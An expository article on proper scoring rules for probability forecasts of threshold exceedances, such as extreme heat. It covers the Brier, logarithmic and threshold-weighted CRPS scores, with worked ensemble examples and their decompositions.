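# Tail-Weighted Proper Scoring Rules for Forecasts of Threshold Exceedances

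## Forecasts of threshold exceedances and the data used to judge them

Tail-weighted proper scoring rules grade probability forecasts where extreme outcomes matter most. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast and the outcome that followed. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and tail-weighted if errors about extreme values count more than errors about ordinary ones. Meteorologists use such rules to compare forecasts of heat, heavy rain and strong wind, and economists have used closely related rules. Many of these forecasts concern a threshold exceedance, the event that the outcome y is above a chosen value t. An exceedance forecast states the probability of that event. For cold spells or low river flows, the same reasoning holds with the inequality reversed.

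In July 2022 the Met Office, the British weather service, gave a 50% chance that the temperature would top 40 °C somewhere in the UK and an 80% chance that it would break the national record of 38.7 °C, set in Cambridge in 2019. The World Meteorological Organization published both figures in *The first Red extreme heat warning issued in UK during European heatwave* (2022). Both events happened when Coningsby in Lincolnshire reached 40.3 °C, according to the Met Office.

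Weather services rely heavily on such forecasts because their warnings often depend on whether a threshold will be exceeded. *Forecasting rare exceedance events* (Baggio and Muzy, 2026) lists temperatures above 30 °C, more than 30 mm of rain in an hour and winds above 90 km/h as examples. Flood agencies also need to know whether water will rise above a levee, crane operators stop work above a certain wind speed, and central banks with an inflation target want to know the chance of overshooting it. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather events* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) points out that a better forecast only gives a warning system the potential to issue more useful warnings, because the system must also account for how the public will respond.

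A single figure does not give these users enough information. In June 2026 the Met Office forecast highs of 37 °C for southern England in its *Red Extreme Heat Warning issued with June temperature records forecast to break*. A rail engineer who must slow trains above 40 °C cannot tell from that figure whether the chance of exceeding 40 °C is one in three or one in a hundred.

### The predictive distribution

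What the engineer needs is the forecaster's full probability distribution for the outcome, the predictive distribution. Its usual form is the cumulative distribution function F: for any value z, F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or lower. The exceedance probability is what remains:

p = 1 − F(t)

One can treat the two British percentages as points on one such curve. An 80% chance of exceeding 38.7 °C means F(38.7) = 0.2, and a 50% chance of exceeding 40 °C means F(40) = 0.5, which leaves a 30% chance of a new record no higher than 40 °C. Since F never falls as z rises, the laws of probability don't allow a forecast to give a higher threshold a greater chance of being exceeded.

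F may be a smooth curve. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its method with a normal distribution with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, and a historical record of 40 °C. The record is one standard deviation below the mean, so about 16% of the probability falls below it and p is about 0.84.

Here "above" means strictly above, so an outcome equal to t does not count as an exceedance, whereas Baggio and Muzy do count it. The choice makes no difference for a continuous quantity, but thermometers and rain gauges report rounded values, so ties occur. Whoever checks the forecast therefore has to apply the same rule to the forecast and to the outcome.

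Forecasters can estimate p by fitting a model directly to the yes-or-no record of past exceedances, or by modeling the whole distribution of the quantity and computing p from F. The first method requires a separate model for each threshold, while the second gives probabilities for all thresholds from a single predictive distribution.

### Ensemble forecasts and a running example

Weather centres mostly express F as an ensemble forecast, a finite set of possible outcomes produced by running a forecast model many times, for instance from slightly different starting conditions. They usually treat each outcome, or member, as equally likely, so the exceedance probability is the share of members above the threshold. Van Velthoven and colleagues used ensembles of 32 to 64 members, including the 50-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

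Five members are enough to show the mechanics. Suppose an ensemble for tomorrow's maximum temperature at one station gives 36, 38, 39, 41 and 43 °C, and the threshold is t = 40 °C. Two of the five members are above it, so p = 2/5 = 0.4. The function F is a staircase that climbs by 0.2 at each member:

| Temperature z (°C) | F(z) | Forecast probability of an outcome above z |
|---|---|---|
| below 36 | 0 | 1 |
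| 36 to just under 38 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 38 to just under 39 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 39 to just under 41 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 41 to just under 43 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 43 and above | 1 | 0 |

If tomorrow's maximum at the station is y = 42 °C, it exceeds the 40 °C threshold by 2 °C. If it is y = 37 °C, it falls 3 °C short. The forecast is the same in both cases.

The staircase also shows how coarse an ensemble's probabilities can be. Any threshold from 39 °C to just under 41 °C gives the same probability of 0.4, and five members allow only six different values of p. With 50 members the smallest probability above zero is 0.02, so an unprocessed ensemble of that size cannot represent a chance of one in a thousand. Its forecast is either zero or at least twenty times too high.

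### Climatology and the base rate

Whether 0.4 is a high probability depends on how often the station passes 40 °C. Climatology is the forecast that always gives the long-run distribution of past outcomes for the place and season. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the example of the maximum temperature in Seattle on 4 July, for which a climatological forecast might be a smoothed version of all the 4 July maxima on record. The forecast is the same a day or a month ahead. It is calibrated by construction, meaning that its probabilities agree with the frequencies of the events, but it is often very spread out because it ignores the current weather.

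The base rate of an exceedance is its climatological probability. Researchers often choose a base rate first, say 1%, and then set the threshold at the value the station has exceeded on 1% of days. Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026), in *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, used this 99th percentile, computed separately for each place and calendar month, as well as the highest value on record for the month.

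A forecast that is calibrated by construction stays calibrated only while the climate doesn't change. The Met Office estimates that the chance of a 40 °C reading somewhere in the UK in a given year was below 1% in 1960, around 2% by 2005 and 4% by 2023. In *Rapidly increasing chance of record UK summer temperatures*, Kay, Dunstone and colleagues (2025) estimated that such a reading is a 1-in-24-year event in the 2023 climate, with an interval from 20 to 29 years. At that fixed rate, the chance of another one would reach 50% in about 16 years. With continued warming, they expect it to reach 50% in 12 years.

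Kay and colleagues got these figures from a large set of climate model runs. Before July 2022 no British station had passed 38.7 °C, so observations alone would have put the base rate of 40 °C at zero. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that, in general, a climatology built from a sample of past values gives zero probability to anything above the sample's maximum. A base rate also depends on the place and period it covers. The 4% is for a whole country over a year, and the figure for one station on one day is far smaller.

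### Scores, cases and the mean score

A score S(F, y) is a penalty computed from one forecast F and one outcome y, so lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery use the opposite sign, so higher is better in their formulas. The most familiar score for an exceedance forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome, coded 1 if the threshold is exceeded and 0 if not.

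One penalty says very little about a forecaster. The British forecast of 50% preceded a reading of 40.3 °C. A rival who had said 95% would have earned a smaller penalty that week, and so would a rival who says 95% before every warm spell. Repetition exposes the second rival. Evaluators therefore compare methods by their mean score over n cases:

mean score = [S(F₁, y₁) + S(F₂, y₂) + … + S(Fₙ, yₙ)] / n

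A case is one forecast paired with its outcome, for one place, one starting time and one lead time (how far ahead the forecast applies). Studies on a global grid usually take a weighted mean over cases, because grid cells shrink towards the poles. Wang and colleagues and Van Velthoven and colleagues both weight each cell by the cosine of its latitude, which does not depend on the observed weather.

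Methods have to be compared on the same cases. Gneiting and Raftery warn that some places and seasons are harder to predict than others, so mean scores from different sets of cases mix the skill of the method with the difficulty of the task. At the station with the 40 °C threshold, a method tested only in March would have an excellent mean score for exceedance forecasts because exceedances are easy to predict in that month.

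The outcome y may also be inaccurate, because it is a measurement or an estimate. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared two standard reference datasets on a global grid for 2020. One was ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a forecast model, and the other was the set of starting fields for ECMWF's operational high-resolution forecast. Over land, 7,754 cases exceeded the historical heat record in ERA5 and 4,102 did in the other dataset, but only 2,548 did in both. About two thirds of the records in ERA5 were therefore not records in the other dataset, although both describe the same weather.

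### Why rare events leave little to go on

Those 7,754 record cases were about one in 600 of the 4,649,708 total. Among some 4.8 million cases in 2022, Van Velthoven and colleagues counted 5,129 exceedances of the old heat record in ERA5. They then raised the threshold in steps of the local standard deviation of the yearly maxima for the month. The count fell to 610 at one standard deviation above the record, 28 at two, and 4 at two and a half.

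Even these counts overstate the evidence. Neighbouring grid cells often sit under the same heatwave, so 28 cases may come from only a handful of weather events. Wang and colleagues had 654 exceedances at their most extreme threshold, but a single hot day in one cell could be counted several times, once for each forecast made for that day. Data for a single location are even scarcer, since forty years would include only one or two instances of a 1-in-24-year event.

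The mean score should include the millions of cases without an exceedance, because some are false alarms that should be penalized, such as a forecast probability of 0.3 for a record that does not occur. On most days in most places, though, every competing method gives a probability near zero and no exceedance occurs, so all the penalties are close to zero and hardly help to distinguish the methods. The most useful cases for comparison are the exceedances themselves and the days on which at least one method gave an exceedance a fairly high probability.

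Baggio and Muzy formalize this intuition for fitting forecast models. They assume normally distributed outcomes whose mean shifts predictably with the data available in advance. The information in the yes-or-no labels then grows roughly with the number of events, which is about 100 for 10,000 days at a base rate of 1%. A model of the full distribution is fitted to the size of all 10,000 outcomes, and its relative advantage grows as exceedances get rarer. They found the same tendency in wind and rainfall forecasts for stations in south-eastern France. The benefit depends on ordinary days being informative about extreme ones, which their model assumes but which may not hold for every kind of extreme.

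### Occurrence, severity and performance on the extreme days

A question about how good a forecast of extremes is may be about how well it predicts whether the threshold will be passed, how well it predicts by how much, or how well the method does on the days when the threshold is passed.

Exceeding the threshold is a binary event, so the single probability p = 0.4 fully describes the five-member ensemble's forecast of it. Outcomes of 42 °C and 49 °C count equally as exceedances, and outcomes of 37 °C and 39.9 °C count equally as non-exceedances.

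The size of the exceedance depends on the upper part of F. If the hottest member were 47 °C instead of 43 °C, p would still be 0.4, but the ensemble would include a much more dangerous day. The average excess over 40 °C across all five members, counting zero for those that stay below, would rise from (1 + 3)/5 = 0.8 °C to (1 + 7)/5 = 1.6 °C. Allen and colleagues note that a score for the event alone cannot measure how well a forecast predicted severity, and that far fewer tools exist for severity than for occurrence.

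Evaluating a forecasting method only on days when the threshold was exceeded selects cases by their outcome. For example, an evaluator would keep a day that reached 42 °C and discard one that reached 37 °C, even though both had the same forecast and nobody could have known beforehand which day would exceed the threshold. The results describe how the method performed on the exceedance days, but using them to rank methods rewards exaggerated forecasts, because the discarded days include the false alarms.

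Mixing up these questions has affected research on extreme heat. Wang and colleagues describe two 2026 studies that seem to disagree. In one, ECMWF's high-resolution physical model had smaller errors than machine-learning models when records were broken. In the other, machine-learning ensembles performed better on probabilistic heat forecasts. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the studies having targeted different forecast quantities and checked them in different ways.

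## The Brier score at a single threshold

For a threshold t, the Brier score of an exceedance forecast is

BS = (p − o)²

where p is the exceedance probability and o is the outcome coded 1 or 0. The penalty is 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right, and 1 for one who was certain and wrong. The five-member ensemble gave p = 0.4 for a maximum above 40 °C. If the station reaches 42 °C, the penalty is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If it reaches only 37 °C, the penalty is (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16. The Met Office's 50% for 40 °C in July 2022 would have cost 0.25 whatever happened, while its 80% for a new national record cost 0.04 and would have cost 0.64 had the old record stood.

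The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared differences between forecast probability and outcome over every category of outcome. A rain forecast has two categories, rain and no rain, which contribute equally, so Brier's original score is twice the modern one and runs from 0 to 2. In his example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19. A forecast of 30% every time would have scored 0.42. On the modern scale those scores are about 0.095 and 0.21. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, still use the doubled form, with its sign reversed.

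Brier wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system" by announcing forecasts they didn't believe because those would score better. A proper score removes this incentive.

### Proper and strictly proper scores

To state the definition exactly, suppose a forecaster believes that the outcome Y follows the distribution G. A score S is proper if, for every such G and every alternative forecast F,

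E_G[S(G, Y)] ≤ E_G[S(F, Y)]

where E_G stands for the average over outcomes drawn from G. The score is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G, so that every dishonest forecast has a higher expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery trace the term to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy, and the idea to I. J. Good in 1952. For a threshold exceedance, the belief is a single probability π and the report is a single probability p.

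Unlike the squared difference, the absolute difference |p − o| is not proper. If the forecaster believes π = 0.4, the expected penalty is 0.4(1 − p) + 0.6p = 0.4 + 0.2p, which is lowest at p = 0. A forecaster who thinks there is a 40% chance of a dangerous day would therefore minimize the expected penalty by forecasting 0%.

The misclassification rate, which counts an error whenever p is on the wrong side of one half, is proper but not strictly proper. With π = 0.4, every report below one half has the same expected penalty of 0.4, so honestly reporting 40% minimizes the expected penalty, but so does reporting 1%. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, use it as their standard example of a score that is proper but not strictly proper.

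Improper scores are sometimes used in practice. Seismologists have ranked earthquake forecasts with the parimutuel gambling score, which treats each forecast as a bet and pays out according to how it compares with the average bet. Serafini and colleagues proved that the score is improper when three or more forecasts compete. If most rivals overestimate the chance of a rare earthquake, a forecaster can expect to gain by forecasting below the true probability. Betting against a single reference model can also reward understating the probability. If the true probability is 0.001 and the reference forecast is 0.004, a forecast of zero has a higher expected payout than a forecast of 0.001.

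### Why the Brier score is strictly proper

The proof for a yes-or-no event takes one line of algebra. The threshold is exceeded with probability π, which costs (1 − p)², and not exceeded with probability 1 − π, which costs p². The expected score is therefore

E[BS] = π(1 − p)² + (1 − π)p² = p² − 2pπ + π = (p − π)² + π(1 − π)

Only (p − π)² depends on the forecast. It is zero when p = π and positive for every other p, so p = π is the only forecast that minimizes the expected score. This holds whether π is the true probability or the forecaster's belief, and in the latter case it means that forecasters minimize the score they expect by reporting what they believe.

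The term (p − π)² is the penalty for the forecaster's error. Overestimates and underestimates of the same size receive the same penalty. For example, if π = 0.4, reports of 0.3 and 0.5 both add 0.01. Gneiting and Raftery recount a 1971 result of Leonard Savage, which implies that any proper score for a yes-or-no event that penalizes errors symmetrically must have a penalty proportional to (p − π)².

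The term π(1 − π) is the penalty that remains even if the forecaster knows the exact probability. It is highest, at 0.25, when π = 0.5, and shrinks towards zero as the event becomes very rare or nearly certain. If the ensemble's forecast of 0.4 is correct, its expected score is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24, all of which is unavoidable.

Hoessly (2025) argues in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that people often misread Brier scores because they overlook this second term. Even forecasts that match the true probabilities score above 0 unless every event was certain to happen or certain not to. A mean score of 0 requires every forecast to be 0 or 1 and correct, which in practice suggests a mistake somewhere. The unavoidable term can also affect the score far more than forecast error does. If the true probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the forecaster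 follows it exactly, the expected score rises by 0.07. Forecasting 0.2 when the true probability is 0.1 adds only 0.01. Hoessly also simulated 1,000 cases with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecasts that matched these probabilities had a median score of 0.167, while forecasts with random errors of up to 0.2 had a median of 0.179. The ranges containing 95% of the simulated scores overlapped, so an evaluator can infer little about forecast quality from a score of 0.17 alone.

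### What the score means for people who act on forecasts

The squared difference has a meaning in terms of decisions. For example, a rail operator can slow the trains at a cost C, or do nothing and lose L if the temperature passes the threshold. Slowing the trains costs C for certain and doing nothing costs pL on average, so the operator should act when p is above the cost-loss ratio c = C/L. If slowing the trains costs £20,000 and buckled track would cost £100,000, then c = 0.2, and the operator should act on a forecast of 0.4.

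Regret is the amount the operator lost beyond what somebody with perfect foresight would have lost. In units of L, it is:

| Decision | Threshold exceeded | Threshold not exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Acts (c below p) | 0 | c |
| Does not act (c above p) | 1 − c | 0 |

An operator who acts before an exceedance has no regret, because one with perfect foresight would also have paid C. An operator who fails to act loses L instead of paying C, so the regret is 1 − c.

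Different users of the same forecast have different values of c. Suppose they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the threshold is exceeded, the users with c above p did not act, and their regret adds up to

∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2

If it is not exceeded, the users with c below p acted for nothing, and their regret adds up to

∫ from 0 to p of c dc = p²/2

Either way the total is half the Brier score. For p = 0.4 it is 0.18 after a 42 °C day and 0.08 after a 37 °C day. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, credit this connection to a 1966 paper by Murphy. Dimitriadis and colleagues double each user's regret so that the integral equals the Brier score. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, omit the factor of one half, although their own table of costs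 gives half the score.

The even spread of users is a questionable assumption. Flores and colleagues discuss an objection from medical statistics that the Brier score averages over cost ratios no clinician would think plausible. A doctor deciding on a biopsy may care only about thresholds between 5% and 20%. Their remedy is to average the regret over only the plausible range, but the resulting score is no longer strictly proper. If every user of a heat forecast has a c between 0.05 and 0.2, all of them act on a forecast of either 0.4 or 0.9, so the restricted score cannot separate the two forecasts.

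An evaluator who doesn't want to choose a range can plot the mean regret against c, which is called a Murphy diagram. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) recommends it alongside single scores. If one forecast's curve lies below another's at every c, that forecast has the lower mean score under every proper scoring rule. Dimitriadis and colleagues found this in a contest to predict, a day ahead, whether the sun would produce a flare of at least class C1.0. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) forecast had lower regret than the Korean Space Weather Agency forecast at every c, and their mean Brier scores were 0.144 and 0.184 respectively.

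### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The true probability π is never observable for a single day, so nobody can compute (p − π)² for one forecast. Over many days, however, an evaluator can group the cases by the probability issued and look at how often the event followed. Murphy used such groups in 1973 to split the mean Brier score into

mean BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Let p_k be the probability issued in group k, f_k the frequency with which the threshold was exceeded in that group, and b the frequency over all cases. Reliability is the average over cases of (p_k − f_k)². Despite its name, it measures the lack of calibration, so a large value is bad. Resolution is the average of (f_k − b)², and it is large when the forecasts sort the cases into groups with very different frequencies. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the outcomes.

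Here is an invented record of 100 summer days for an ensemble that issued only three different probabilities:

| Forecast p_k | Days | Exceedances | Frequency f_k | Contribution to reliability | Contribution to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.0015 | 0.0135 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.0360 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.0045 | 0.0525 |

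Uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the mean score is 0.0045 − 0.0525 + 0.16 = 0.112, the same figure as averaging the 100 separate penalties. A forecaster who said 0.2 every day would have been calibrated, with a reliability term of zero, but would have had no resolution and scored 0.16. Most of the ensemble's advantage over this constant forecast comes from the ten days on which it gave 0.8. Replacing 0 by 0.05 and 0.4 by 0.3 would reduce the reliability term to zero and the score to 0.1075. Relabeling the groups in this way cannot improve the resolution, which requires a forecast that distinguishes better between days.

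Brier noted that good agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies is not enough, and that useful forecasts are mostly the ones near 0 and 1. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score has the same kind of decomposition.

If the forecasts take many different values, someone has to group them into bins, and the terms change with the choice of bins. Small groups are also noisy. Ten days with a true probability of 0.8 will often produce seven or nine exceedances, which makes the reliability term positive even though the forecast was right. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid bins by fitting a curve for the observed frequency that never falls as the forecast probability rises, and computing the terms from that curve.

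### The score on rare events

Suppose the station exceeds the threshold on 2% of days, and nothing known beforehand distinguishes one day from another, so π = 0.02 every day. The best forecast is then always 0.02, with an expected score of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Always forecasting 0 adds (0 − 0.02)² = 0.0004, for an expected score of 0.0200, and always forecasting 0.04 gives the same score.

A forecaster who gives the event zero probability has the same expected score as one who forecasts twice its true probability, and both score only 2% worse than the best possible forecast. Any higher forecast scores worse than a forecast of 0. For example, a constant forecast of 0.05 has an expected score of 0.0205. Serafini and colleagues show that this holds generally: for any event with a true probability π below one half, a forecast of 0 has a better expected score than any forecast above 2π.

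Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers this a reason to abandon the score. The paper's main example is an event with probability 1/10 and two constant forecasts, 0 and 1/4. The Brier score is lower for 0, by 1/80. Jewson calls the zero forecast a disaster because the event it rules out happens one time in ten, whereas 1/4 is inexact but still conveys that the event is fairly unlikely. Similarly, for an event with probability 1/1000, a forecast of 0 scores better than 1/400. Jewson's explanation is that people judge small probabilities by their ratios, while the Brier score uses their differences.

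Jewson presents this as an appeal to intuition, and the cost-loss argument helps show what the intuition depends on. With π = 1/10, users whose c is below 0.1 ought to protect themselves every day. A forecast of 0 leaves all of them unprotected, and their avoidable losses, integrated over c, are 0.005. A forecast of 1/4 leads all of them to protect themselves, but it also leads users with c between 0.1 and 0.25 to pay for protection that isn't worth it, with avoidable losses of 0.01125. If c is spread evenly across users, the zero forecast does less harm. If protection is cheap compared with the damage, as it often is for heatwaves and floods, nearly all users have a c below 0.1, and the forecast of 1/4 is much better. Jewson had in mind evaluators who cannot specify the users' decisions in advance, but they still have to pick a score, and each proper score amounts to an assumption about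 the spread of c.

### The logarithmic score

Jewson's replacement is the likelihood of the observed outcomes under the forecast. Its negative logarithm is the logarithmic score, which is −ln p if the threshold is exceeded and −ln(1 − p) if it is not. This score is strictly proper and corresponds to users whose cost-loss ratios c have a density proportional to 1/(c(1 − c)), which is highest near 0 and 1. Roulston and Smith derive this by comparing slopes, and it also follows from the regret table. With that weight, the regret after an exceedance is the integral of 1/c from p to 1, which is −ln p.

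For the event with π = 0.02, the two scores compare as follows:

| Constant forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200 | infinite |
| 0.001 | 0.0200 | 0.139 |
| 0.01 | 0.0197 | 0.102 |
| 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| 0.04 | 0.0200 | 0.104 |
| 0.10 | 0.0260 | 0.149 |

Part of the difference between the Brier and logarithmic scores is only scale, and multiplying every score by a constant does not change rankings. But the two scores can rank forecasts differently when the forecasts have large errors on opposite sides of the true probability. Roulston and Smith compare forecasts of 0.05 and 0.475 for an event with probability 0.25. The 0.05 forecast is slightly closer and has the lower expected Brier score, while the 0.475 forecast has the lower expected logarithmic score. The scores can also disagree when an evaluator pools common and rare events. Forecasting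 0.51 when the true probability is 0.50 and forecasting 0.03 when it is 0.02 each add 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, but the error on the rare event adds about ten times as much to the expected logarithmic score as the error on the common one.

Supporters of the logarithmic score also argue that it is the only smooth proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. This argument matters when there are three or more categories, but not for a threshold exceedance, because p fixes the probability of both outcomes.

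The main objection to the logarithmic score is the infinite entry in the table. One exceedance after a forecast of 0 makes the mean infinite, however good the other forecasts are. In the solar-flare contest, the Korean forecast had the third-best mean Brier score of the four that Dimitriadis and colleagues tabulate (0.184, ahead of a forecast from Trinity College Dublin at 0.193), but its mean logarithmic score was infinite, which put it last. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat a zero probability for something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin".

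*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) answers that nobody should give zero probability to a possible event. That is a fair rule for a person choosing a probability, but an ensemble's probability is the fraction of its members above the threshold, which can be zero by chance. If the event has a 2% probability and each of 50 members independently has the same chance of being above the threshold, no member will be above it in about 36% of forecasts. The event will still occur after 2% of those forecasts, so even an ideal ensemble would get an infinite penalty about once in 137 forecasts.

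Forecasters can replace zero probabilities, but they must choose a method. Roulston and Smith add a fictitious extra member and split it equally between the two outcomes, a fix they call crude. For a 50-member ensemble with no members above the threshold, this gives 0.5/51, or about 0.0098. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case of each outcome, gives 1/52, or about 0.019. If the event's true probability is 1 in 1,000, these estimates are roughly ten and nineteen times the true value.

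The logarithmic score is also less of a safeguard against zero forecasts than Jewson suggests. Jewson writes that the likelihood favours the nonzero forecast in every sample, but this is true only of samples that contain at least one event. Until an event occurs, a forecast of 0 has a perfect logarithmic score. If the daily probability is 1 in 1,000, about 69% of years pass without an event. The logarithmic score also doesn't need much less data than the Brier score to separate forecasts of rare events. Serafini and colleagues compared constant forecasts of 0.001 and a third of that over 10,000 cases. With either score, it would take about a dozen events before a confidence interval favoured the higher forecast, which itself implies ten.

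Serafini and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score where overconfidence may put lives at risk and the Brier score where it is less dangerous. This is sensible for smooth predictive distributions that never reach zero. For raw ensembles, however, the logarithmic score partly measures the method used to replace zeros. The Brier score can use the ensemble counts unchanged. Small ensembles get worse scores under both rules, but evaluators can correct the Brier score for ensemble size.

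## Integrating the Brier score over thresholds

At a threshold of 40 °C, the five-member ensemble has a Brier score of 0.36 whether the station reaches 42 °C or 49 °C. At a threshold of 41 °C, its exceedance probability drops to 0.2, and its Brier score on a 42 °C day is 0.64. Someone concerned about dangerous heat in general has little reason to prefer either threshold. One remedy is to add up the Brier scores at every threshold.

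Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, arrived at this idea while looking for ways to pay people for stating honest probability distributions. An experimenter could pick a number u and score the person's stated probability that the unknown value lies at or below u. A person who doesn't know u should be honest everywhere, but the payment depends heavily on the arbitrary choice of u. Matheson and Winkler therefore paid the integral of the score over all u. They also wanted a score that was sensitive to distance, unlike the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability density at the value that occurred and so gives no credit for probability placed close by. The usual reference for the method is their journal paper, *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (1976).

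### From one threshold to all of them

For any threshold z, let 1{y ≤ z} be 1 if the outcome is at or below z and 0 if it is above. The Brier score at z is then

BS(z) = (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})²

This is the same penalty as before, because the exceedance probability is 1 − F(z) and the outcome code is 1 − 1{y ≤ z}. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is its integral over all thresholds:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

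An ensemble's F is constant between members, so the integral is a sum of rectangles. For the running example and an outcome of 42 °C, they are:

| Thresholds z (°C) | Forecast probability of an outcome above z | Outcome above z? | Brier score | Width (°C) | Contribution (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 to 38 | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 38 to 39 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 39 to 40 | 0.4 | yes | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
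| 40 to 41 | 0.4 | yes | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 41 to 42 | 0.2 | yes | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 42 to 43 | 0.2 | no | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

Below 36 °C and above 43 °C the forecast was certain and right, so those thresholds add nothing. The total is 1.64 °C.

To emphasise some thresholds, an evaluator multiplies the Brier score at z by a non-negative weight w(z):

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

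Matheson and Winkler suggested giving more weight to regions of particular interest to the experimenter. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, turned the weighted score, now known as the threshold-weighted CRPS, into a method for comparing forecasts in the tails or centre of a variable's range.

The most common weight is 1 above a threshold t and 0 below it. With t = 40 °C, only the last three rows of the table contribute, and the twCRPS is 0.36 + 0.64 + 0.04 = 1.04 °C. The other 0.60 °C of the CRPS comes from thresholds below 40 °C. If the station reaches only 37 °C, the twCRPS is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.24 °C.

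A weight of 1 everywhere gives the ordinary CRPS. Putting all the weight on a single threshold gives the Brier score at that threshold, and spreading the weight over a few thresholds gives a weighted sum of Brier scores. With equal weights, this sum is equivalent to the ranked probability score, which meteorologists were already using for ordered categories when Matheson and Winkler wrote.

The Brier score has no unit, but the width of each rectangle is in degrees, so the CRPS and the twCRPS above t have the unit of the outcome. In Fahrenheit, the ensemble's 1.04 would become 1.87. Temperature and rainfall scores would need rescaling before averaging them together made sense. For a forecast that names a single value with certainty, the CRPS is the absolute error. Such a forecast of 39 °C before a 42 °C day has a CRPS of 3 °C and a twCRPS above 40 °C of 2 °C, the part of the error that lies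 above the threshold.

### Why the weighted score is proper

Suppose a forecaster believes that the outcome follows G and reports F. At each threshold the algebra for the Brier score applies, with 1 − G(z) as the believed probability of an exceedance and 1 − F(z) as the reported one. The expected penalty at z is (F(z) − G(z))² + G(z)(1 − G(z)). Multiplying by the weight and integrating gives

E_G[twCRPS(F, Y)] = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − G(z))² dz + ∫ w(z) G(z)(1 − G(z)) dz

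This step swaps the average over outcomes with the integral over thresholds, which is valid because the integrand is nonnegative. Only the first term depends on the report. That term is nonnegative and equals zero when F = G, so the twCRPS is proper.

The same argument applies to any mixture of proper scores with non-negative weights. An honest report minimizes the expected value of each score, so it also minimizes their weighted sum. If some thresholds had negative weights, forecasters could gain by misreporting their probabilities there. The weight may vary with place, season or anything else known in advance, but it must not depend on the outcome. Van Velthoven and colleagues meet this condition by setting their thresholds from historical records.

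The expected score must also be finite. For the ordinary CRPS, it is enough that G has a finite mean. If G has an upper tail so heavy that its mean is infinite, the second term is infinite for every report, and the expected score cannot rank forecasts.

Matheson and Winkler interpreted the first term as a reward for honesty and the second as a reward for expertise, because the second term shrinks as the forecaster's justified uncertainty shrinks. For a forecaster who believes the five-member distribution, the second term contributes 0.24 °C for thresholds from 40 to 41 °C and 0.16 °C for each of the next two degrees, a total of 0.56 °C. Reporting that the temperature will certainly stay below 40 °C adds 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.24 °C, which raises the expected penalty to 0.80 °C.

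### Forecasts that tie

If w is positive everywhere, the score is strictly proper among distributions with finite expected scores, because two different distribution functions must differ over some interval of thresholds, and the positive weight there makes the first term positive. The ordinary CRPS, with w = 1, is the standard case.

A weight of 0 below t removes this guarantee. Consider a second ensemble with members at 5, 10, 15, 41 and 43 °C. Its distribution function equals that of the running example from 40 °C upwards, so the two ensembles have the same twCRPS whatever the outcome, even though the second is absurd for a summer day. A forecaster judged only by this score has no reason to take care over how the lower 60% of the probability is spread. The total of 60% still matters, because the range that counts starts at 40 °C, where F is 0.6.

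Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, argue that this loss often matters little, since the evaluator has already chosen to look at only some outcomes. They rely on a narrower property, strict local propriety, which Holzmann and Klar defined in 2017. A score is strictly locally proper if it depends only on the probabilities a forecast gives to outcomes with positive weight, and if only forecasts that agree on those probabilities share the lowest expected score. Holzmann and Klar showed that the twCRPS with a weight of 1 above t has this property.

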